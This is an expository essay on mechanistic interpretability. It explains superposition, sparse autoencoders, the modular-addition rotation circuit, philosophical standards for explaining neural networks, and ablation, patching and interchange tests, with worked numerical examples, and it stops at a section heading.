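# How interpretability research programmes are judged, and what counts as explaining a neural network

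## Background on features, circuits and the programmes that study them

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Its researchers have worked in a succession of research programmes, each with shared basic assumptions, methods and standards for what counts as a result. Several of these programmes raised high hopes at first and later stopped being central to the field.

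### What a network computes

A neural network is arranged in layers, each of which uses simple arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −3, and the bias is zero, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 3, it would output 4. A neuron's output is called its activation. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call activation space.

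A language model converts words into lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. These lists, called activations, change with every input, while the model's weights, also called parameters, stay fixed after training.

Training sets a network's weights through many small corrections, each of which makes the network slightly better at its task. Nobody decides what a given neuron will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the grower controls the water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

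Researchers can read every weight in a trained network, record every neuron at once, and silence or stimulate chosen neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 summary for lay readers, says that the mathematics of each neuron is simple and fully understood, but why all those operations produce the observed behaviour is not. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect, although they had all the weights from the start. The weights specify exactly how to run the network, but a person who reads them still cannot predict what it will do with a new input, or find the part to change when it goes wrong.

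### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

An explanation therefore needs larger and more meaningful parts than single weights. Much of the vocabulary for these parts comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's head or, in a language model, the fact that a text is in French. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of networks and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion in which the neurons of a layer are active. The direction may involve a single neuron or combine many.

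A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carries out a task. In InceptionV1, features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars. Amodei gives the example of a language model prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" activates one for "Austin".

Researchers still disagree about what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so a mixture such as "cat plus car" qualifies as much as "cat" does. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has found but no chemist has named. The third, which they tentatively adopted, counts properties that a sufficiently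 large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. The essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* still lists the lack of a definition among the field's unsolved problems.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle element common to all three. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Circuits made of such neurons quickly become unreadable. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

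### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which works because most features are rarely active.

The smallest instructive case has three features and two neurons. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' version, the features are colours. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−½, 0.87) and blue along (−½, −0.87), so the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The model stores an input as the sum of the arrows of its active features. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow, and a ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

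| Active features | Stored point | Reading for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers the right features at half strength. When all three are equally active, their arrows cancel, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could distinguish this case from one in which no features are active.

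The outcome depends on how often features coincide. If each of three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then 99 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and all three coincide once in a million inputs. A network that would otherwise have to drop a feature does better to accept these rare coincidences.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements by itself. They trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.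 Larger spaces have far more room because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. The paper therefore defines superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap, and also requires that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even when nothing is in superposition. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally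 common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. The average prediction error (log loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store its features in overlapping directions, researchers have to work back from the activations to directions that nobody has listed for them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that they train for this purpose on activations recorded from the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give it a compact form:

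c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is a recorded activation vector. Each row of the matrix M is a direction of length one, and the rows form a dictionary that usually has more entries than x has components. The encoder measures how far x lies along each direction and adds a bias b, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The resulting vector c lists how strongly each entry is active. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activity and sums the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity in c, weighted by α.

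A numerical example shows the trade-off. Suppose the dictionary holds the three colour directions, with zero bias and α = 0.1, and the recorded activation is (0.9, 0.1). The encoder computes 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54, and the ReLU keeps only the first, so the decoder returns (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.09, which gives a loss of 0.10. Combining 0.96 of red with 0.12 of green would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty would be about 0.107. The reconstruction with one active entry therefore has the lower loss, despite its small error. Training repeats this calculation over a huge number of activations and adjusts M and b to reduce the loss.

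Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices for the encoder and decoder and trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. The one they studied most closely had 4,096, including entries for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of the method, describes a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of c.

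The loss has no term for what an entry means. A person or another language model labels the entry afterwards by reading the passages on which it is active and guessing what they have in common. The loss also has no term for what the network goes on to do with its activations, so Bricken and colleagues could treat an entry's effect on the output as a separate check on its label.

Researchers also study activations through probing, steering and ablation, with or without an SAE. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in French. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change what the model does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, the model brought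 up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the computation to see what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's", fell the most.

### The programmes and the two questions about them

During the 2010s, many researchers studying large networks tried to explain individual decisions using attribution maps, which assign each pixel or word of the input a share of the responsibility. Over a similar period, which *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* dates from about 2012 to 2021, others studied single neurons and, towards the end, the circuits that connect them. Polysemantic neurons made this work difficult. After *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, the entries of sparse dictionaries replaced neurons as the unit of study. Amodei reports more than 30 million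 features from one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and by 2025 researchers were tracing circuits made of such features, including the Dallas example. Sparse dictionaries have their own difficulties but remain in use, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two-part loss to train them. Proposed successors include parameter decomposition, which splits the weights, rather than the activations, into components that each do one job. Another is the natural language autoencoder, which Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) introduced in May. It uses one language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second to rebuild the activation from that description.

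People who fund an interpretability programme, join it or rely on its results first need to know what would count as success. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by whether it lets people predict a network's behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, or reach some other practical goal. A programme could do well by one of these standards and poorly by the other.

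The second question is when researchers should drop a programme. Failed tests are the obvious reason, but researchers may also come to want a different kind of explanation, or quicker help with present problems. Anthropic's team has turned towards safety work that should be useful within 18 months, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind. The reason for dropping a programme matters in practice, because only failed tests give researchers a reason to distrust its results.

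## Deciding what an explanation of a network has to achieve

Someone asking for an explanation of a neural network may want to know why it gave a particular output, how it performs a certain kind of task, or why training made it work that way. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of the image will highlight the label, which accounts for this output but does not show why CLIP goes by the label when the apple is in plain view. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows this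 can predict similar mistakes with other objects and labels, but it does not explain why training produces such neurons.

Mechanistic interpretability has mostly tried to find out what trained networks have learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a companion field, "learning mechanics", to explain how and why mechanisms form during training. Philosophers and researchers disagree about what a good explanation is partly because they are asking different questions. Their standards are easiest to compare on a network that researchers understand unusually well.

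### A network that adds by rotation

The small network that learned clock arithmetic comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, both smaller than a fixed number *p*, and must return the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. At first the networks only memorised their training examples. Much later they rather suddenly began to answer new examples correctly, a pattern called grokking.

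The trained network treats numbers as rotations. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, so with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1 each step from one number to the next is a seventh of a turn. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, in the same way that a remainder ignores multiples of 7. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Apart from a separate strength for each frequency, its score for a candidate answer *c* is then approximately

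score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

With *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the correct answer is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The scores are as follows.

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
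| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

At *c* = 1 the difference *a* + *b* − *c* is exactly 7, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For the other candidates the cosines partly cancel. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.62. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and the others score −0.5. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight frequencies.

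Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the weights and activations and by ablating chosen frequencies. They also used it to follow the training, and found that the rotation mechanism grew gradually while the network still seemed only to memorise. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

### Derivation from laws and causal mechanism

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) contrast the law "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which may be just as true, but only by coincidence. Laws are attractive because they cover cases nobody has examined yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi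 worry that interpretability researchers who list a model's features one by one are like a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem and learns nothing about how beetles evolved.

The account of modular addition meets half of this demand. The formula entails the network's answer for every pair of numbers, but the general truths in the derivation are theorems of trigonometry, which hold whether or not any network uses them. The derivation still needs a law about when training leads networks to use rotations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for something like this by extending the idea from addition to other operations, such as composing permutations. Later results made a simple law less likely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that simple one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies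 as there are numbers, that one-layer transformers used far fewer, and that different training settings led to different circuits. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover these variants.

Another difficulty with derivation is that every output of a network follows by arithmetic from its weights and input, so a derivation is always available but rarely enlightening. Derivations can also run in both directions. From the answer 1, the input 5 and the rule for remainders, we can deduce that the other input was 3, but the answer does not explain why that input was 3. Philosophers have long raised this objection against Hempel and Oppenheim, and many turned to causal accounts instead.

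The "new mechanists" hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. According to Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, researchers taking this approach break a system's behaviour into sub-tasks (decomposition), find the part that performs each one (localisation) and, where possible, rebuild the behaviour from what they have learned (recomposition). Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier studied by Olah and colleagues. The detector involves about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons into families, traced their connections back to the input and found that edge filters feed line detectors, which in turn feed curve detectors. One of them then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match this description,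 and the artificial circuit responded to images much as the trained one did. The main argument for such explanations is that they show where to intervene and give some idea of what will happen on unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook think that safety in high-stakes uses depends on them.

The work on modular addition is strong by this standard because it identifies parts and tests them by removing them. The cosine formula alone would not be enough, because it gives the final scores but not the steps, and differently trained networks can reach correct answers by different steps. A mechanist needs to know where in the network each cosine arises and which components multiply the cosines together.

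Strict mechanists may object that a network is a mathematical specification, not a mechanism. The same network can run on many kinds of chip, and they would expect a complete mechanistic explanation to include the physical parts. Rabiza replies that researchers can treat explanations of networks as "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out physical detail. This seems adequate for most purposes, since a network that adds by rotation still does so on another computer.

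Choosing which parts to use is a harder problem. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without regarding any of these levels as the real one, and which level is useful depends on what they want to do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly notes that more than one circuit would usually reproduce a given behaviour. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes SAE features as underdetermined if they are treated as mechanisms.

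A larger SAE dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. This is an anomaly for the SAE programme if its researchers set out to find the network's own units. It is not a concern if they wanted a description at a convenient level of detail, since a network, like a territory on a map, can be described at more than one scale.

### Short descriptions

Another tradition links understanding with compression. On this view, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce them or predict new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of a pendulum, whose positions over time reduce to one equation and a starting point. They add that compression is not enough for understanding, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier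 to understand.

Networks that generalise well may have short descriptions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grokking typically comes with a fall in a network's description length, as if the network had replaced a long list of memorised cases with a rule. For modular addition, the rule is much shorter than the list. With *p* = 113, the value that Chughtai and colleagues use, a complete table of answers has 12,769 entries. The rotation account replaces the table with one formula and a handful of frequencies.

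An even shorter description, however, is "add the numbers and take the remainder". This reproduces every correct answer but contains no information about how the network finds them. Compression therefore favours the right explanation only if researchers apply it to the internal computation as well as to the outputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build this into a mathematical framework in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They score an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity, and look for ways to rearrange a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. To meet such a standard, the cosine formula still needs a list of what it omits, including the unequal strengths of the frequencies and whatever the network computes besides the rotations.

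### The training process as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, also value compactness, but they look for it in how a network is set up and trained. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge of what objects look like is stored in millions of weights. They compare tic-tac-toe, where a few rules are enough for perfect play, with Go, where nobody has such rules. If the trained network is more like Go, its compact description consists of three things that people chose: the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (what training rewards) and the learning rule (how the weights change). They conjecture that brains, too, may be easier to understand through the rules of their development than through the connections that result.

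The argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a page of readable rules for a large language model, but modular addition shows its limit. Everyone who trained a network on that task knew its architecture, objective and learning rule, but this did not let them predict that it would add by rotation. The training code explains the network only when combined with a theory of how that code leads to the result.

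Researchers have since worked on that theory for modular addition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described precisely explaining why these features emerge as an open problem. It studied a simplified two-layer network whose inputs were shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and found that the network learned the strongest wave first. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a "lottery ticket" explanation, in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the random starting weights favour one of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that analyses of this competition describe the weights in terms of frequencies from the start, and so presuppose that frequencies are relevant to the task. It tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data instead. One paper reverse-engineered the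 finished network, but researchers were still working on why training produces it more than three years later, even though modular addition is one of the simplest tasks anyone has studied.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, suggest a less demanding way to answer the same question, without following the training step by step. They start from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where a short formula describes many neurons fairly well as edge filters. The formula makes V1 intelligible because a person can see, without calculating, how removing some orientations would harm edge detection. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict the responses of V1 neurons more accurately, but nobody has a comparable formula for these networks. Cao and Yamins propose asking what the system has to achieve and how many different solutions would achieve it. For example,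 an early model by Olshausen and Field, a kind of sparse autoencoder, had to transmit images with as little activity as possible, and it developed filters that resemble those in V1. A task explains a structure if every good solution to the task has that structure, but if there are many dissimilar solutions, the one that researchers observe is mostly an accident of history.

For modular addition, there is a proof that the rotation solution maximises the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. In the worked example, the margin is 0.38 with one frequency and 3.5 with three, which shows why several frequencies help. Yet some training settings can lead to other mechanisms, so the task does not determine every detail. This is roughly what one would expect from Cao and Yamins' "contravariance principle", which Kästner and Crook summarise as the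 claim that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar solutions. Modular addition is not a complex task. A large language model faces much tighter constraints, which is a reason to hope that findings about one such model will carry over to others. A practical weakness of reasoning from constraints is that it may explain why a network contains a certain kind of structure without helping anyone find the part that needs repair.

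### A definition and a set of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have made the most systematic attempt to combine these ideas into a standard for interpretability. They count an explanation as a valid mechanistic one if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level. It concerns the network itself and leaves out the software around it, such as the method for choosing words from the network's probabilities.
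- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network. An explanation of a falling pen that involves the aether fails this condition, however neatly the story runs.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It follows the process step by step from cause to effect. "Metals expand when heated" cites a law, whereas an account of atoms that vibrate harder and move apart describes a mechanism.
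- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

The rotation account meets all four. It concerns only the network, its frequencies are present in the weights, its steps run from input to output, and it would have failed if ablating the important frequencies had made no difference. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that many current mechanistic interpretations, by contrast, do not meet proper standards of falsifiability.

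The definition's restriction to the model excludes much of what people worry about in practice, since an AI agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its prompts and other agents, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. The rule "add and take the remainder" has only behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness presupposes that the network contains a definite explanation to match, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is exactly one. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition, which challenges that claim. The two positions are closer on how exact the match must be, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision depends on the purpose, and that a guarantee of safety needs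 a finer account than a crude attempt at steering.

Validity is also a low bar. A complete record of every multiplication the network performs on an input meets all four conditions, and nobody would learn anything from it. To separate good explanations from merely valid ones, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and the tradition of Hempel and Oppenheim. They regard three as most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary. They give formulas for the virtues, among them these:

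Accuracy: Acc(*E*) = P(*x* | *E*)

Description length: DL(*E*) = |*E*|, in bits

Hard-to-varyness: hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

Accuracy is the probability that the explanation *E* assigns to the observations *x* that researchers based it on. Description length is the number of bits needed to write *E* down for someone who already knows the background theory. In the last formula, *k*(*E*) measures complexity, and description length can be used for it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises hv. Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits and gives the observations a probability of 1/8. The base-2 logarithm of 1/8 is −3, so hv is −3 − 20 = −23. A patch that adds 5 bits and raises the probability to 1/2 lowers hv to −1 − 25 = −26, so it does not improve on the original. If a patch with the same effect on probability added only 1 bit, it would raise hv to −1 − 21 = −22, and the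 original would not be hard to vary.

The formula does not quite express the idea behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an altered explanation should do worse on new data, but Acc covers only the data already in use. Also, hv is accuracy minus complexity, so it is more a particular way of weighing two other virtues against each other than an additional virtue.

They then rate four methods by how far each one takes the virtues into account.

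| Method | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of inputs or activations | Gives testable predictions; the number of clusters controls simplicity | Offers no causal account; is rarely accurate for complex models |
| SAEs | Can be tested on new data; one dictionary serves for all activations of a layer | Some active entries hardly affect the output; dictionaries grow without clear justification |
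| Circuit analysis | Gives causal claims that interventions can refute | Treats tasks separately; rarely appeals to general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly; usually require a causal account | Have no known extension to much larger models |

Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance, get the best ratings. SAEs are rated higher if researchers choose them by description length instead of by the number of active entries. Ayonrinde helped to develop that variant, and Jaburi has worked on compact proofs, so they are partly rating their own methods. Still, the weaknesses in the table are specific enough for others to check. The complaint about SAEs is the most consequential, because entries that make no difference to the output are free parameters, which can make almost any explanation fit.

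### Whether the virtues point to truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the virtues as reliable indicators of truth, not merely as conveniences, and refer to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence. The modular-addition network helps to assess this claim.

"Add and take the remainder" is accurate, very short and successful on new inputs, and almost any edit ruins it, but it is false as an account of the network's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can fairly answer that it describes no mechanism and so never qualifies for comparison. In that case, the causal condition excludes it, rather than the virtues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the virtues a similarly modest role. They can limit the set of candidate explanations or make some more probable in advance, but a claim that a certain component performs a certain step needs causal evidence.

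Simplicity can also mislead us when we choose among explanations that do describe a mechanism. Partway through training, the network contains both the rotation mechanism and many memorised answers, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as noise that badly hampers the general algorithm. An account that mentions only rotations is too simple at that stage, though it is nearly correct after the cleanup phase. Whether simplicity is a good guide therefore depends on how far training has simplified the network, and nobody knows that in advance for a large language model.

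Unification has a similar problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves cite the observation that conspiracy theories connect many facts and explain oddities that the official story leaves out. They reply that such theories are not simple. This is usually right, but by replying this way they concede that a false theory can score very well on some virtues.

A direct test would score two rival explanations of one network on the virtues, then intervene on the network to see which explanation the results support. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with a suitable pair. Chughtai and colleagues, and later Dashiell Stander and colleagues, gave accounts of the same model that both looked valid but contradict each other. The published ratings compare methods rather than individual explanations, so they do not settle such a case. Until someone has run direct tests on a fair number of networks, the virtues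 are best used to choose between explanations that have already survived causal tests.

### Whether one person must be able to grasp the explanation

One person can keep everything about the modular-addition network in mind, but not everything about a large model. Amodei gives a figure of more than 30 million features for a single model. Reading a label for each, at one a minute without sleep, would take a person 57 years. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that long could count as understanding.

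Lillicrap and Kording's demand for compactness suggests that it could not. The philosophical concept of intelligibility suggests the same, since it concerns what scientists can do with a theory. However, *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) notes that philosophers framed the concept mainly for physics, and that it is unclear how it applies to sciences such as neuroscience, which have many models and no fundamental theory. Cao and Yamins set a looser requirement. They want an explanation to be "cognitively manipulable", but they allow a person to manipulate it indirectly, using tools that answer questions about it. A scientist may understand a system that no one could picture as a whole if they can change one factor and quickly see what follows.

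Kästner and Crook expect much of the problem to shrink, because patterns recur within a network and a few sentences can describe a circuit of 50,000 parameters. They also doubt that networks contain structures too alien for people to grasp, since scientists have always invented new concepts when existing ones were inadequate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more guarded. Their weak principle of explanatory optimism is the belief that people can understand most of what matters in such systems, with the help of memory aids and other tools. They consider the principle essential to the field but offer no argument that it is true. Rabiza adds that an explanation can satisfy an expert and be useless to everyone else, so different audiences may need accounts of the same mechanism at different levels.

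If a tool only stores and retrieves an explanation whose parts people have checked, relying on it is no stranger than relying on a library. If another neural network composes the answers, the user has a second system to understand and needs some other reason to trust it. How much an explanation must cover also depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to remove one known fault can manage with a good account of one circuit. Someone looking for dangers that nobody has thought to ask about needs an overview, which a collection of correct answers to separate questions may not provide.

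## Testing whether an explanation fits the network

If an explanation of a network is right, some changes inside the network should alter its output predictably and others should make no difference. Researchers test explanations by making such changes. The easiest tests involve one component and a handful of inputs. The strictest cover every possible input and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect.

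An explanation can match a network's outputs, which *How far can observation take us* calls "observational faithfulness", and still be wrong about how the network computes them. For example, a network that adds three numbers as (*a* + *b*) + *c* always gives the same output as one that adds them as *a* + (*b* + *c*). Researchers have to interfere with the intermediate steps to tell which method a network uses.

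### Ablation and activation patching

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number gets and passes on a weighted mixture of information about the numbers. The proposed explanation is that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. If so, the order of the numbers should not matter. The researchers therefore zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

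This kind of ablation shows whether a component matters, but not what it contributes. Activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, can show more. In the Dallas example, researchers might replace one activation with the value it has when the prompt mentions Oakland. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that activation carries information about the place that the network uses to answer.

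The results of an ablation test depend on what researchers put in place of the original activation. They may use zero, the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). Suppose a network answers "yes" when the outputs of two components add up to more than 4. Component A outputs 1 or −1 depending on the input, and component B always outputs 4. To test the claim that A alone is the circuit, researchers ablate B. With mean ablation, B still contributes 4 and the circuit gets every answer right. With zero ablation, the sum never exceeds 1, so the network always answers "no" and the circuit looks incomplete.

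In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method could greatly alter the faithfulness scores of published circuits. They concluded that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

Ablation can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between researchers, one participant argues that mean ablation disturbs the network's internal scaling, that resampling can bring in contradictory information, and that a component may exist partly to cancel another one. A poor score might then result from a flaw in the test. Another participant sees no reason to rule out the simpler possibility that the explanation is wrong. A single score cannot settle this, so a circuit that does well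 under several kinds of ablation has much better support than one that does well only under the kind its discoverers chose.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test an exact prediction. Researchers write down the algorithm that they think the network follows and match each intermediate result to a place in the network. Suppose they hypothesize that a network computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. On the input (1, 2, 3), *a* + *b* is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), *a* + *b* is 9. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), record the activation that supposedly holds *a* + *b*, and put it into the same place in the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network now computes 9 + 3 and outputs 12.

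An output of 12 would be encouraging, but these inputs are a poor choice for telling hypotheses apart. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two numbers in (1, 2, 3) with their counterparts raises the answer by 6. Taking the activation from a run on (4, 6, 9) works better.

| What the patched activation really holds | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 6, 9) |
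|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers repeat the exchange for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network does what the algorithm predicts:

interchange accuracy = pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the exchange ÷ pairs tested

Geiger and colleagues developed this test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). If the network and the algorithm give matching outputs under every such exchange, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description with the same causal structure. The test is stricter than ordinary patching because the output has to change to one particular value. It covers only the steps in the algorithm, not other activity in the network. A pass is also weaker evidence if researchers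 searched a vast number of possible places for the inner sum, since a false explanation may then pass too.

### Causal scrubbing and the share of loss recovered

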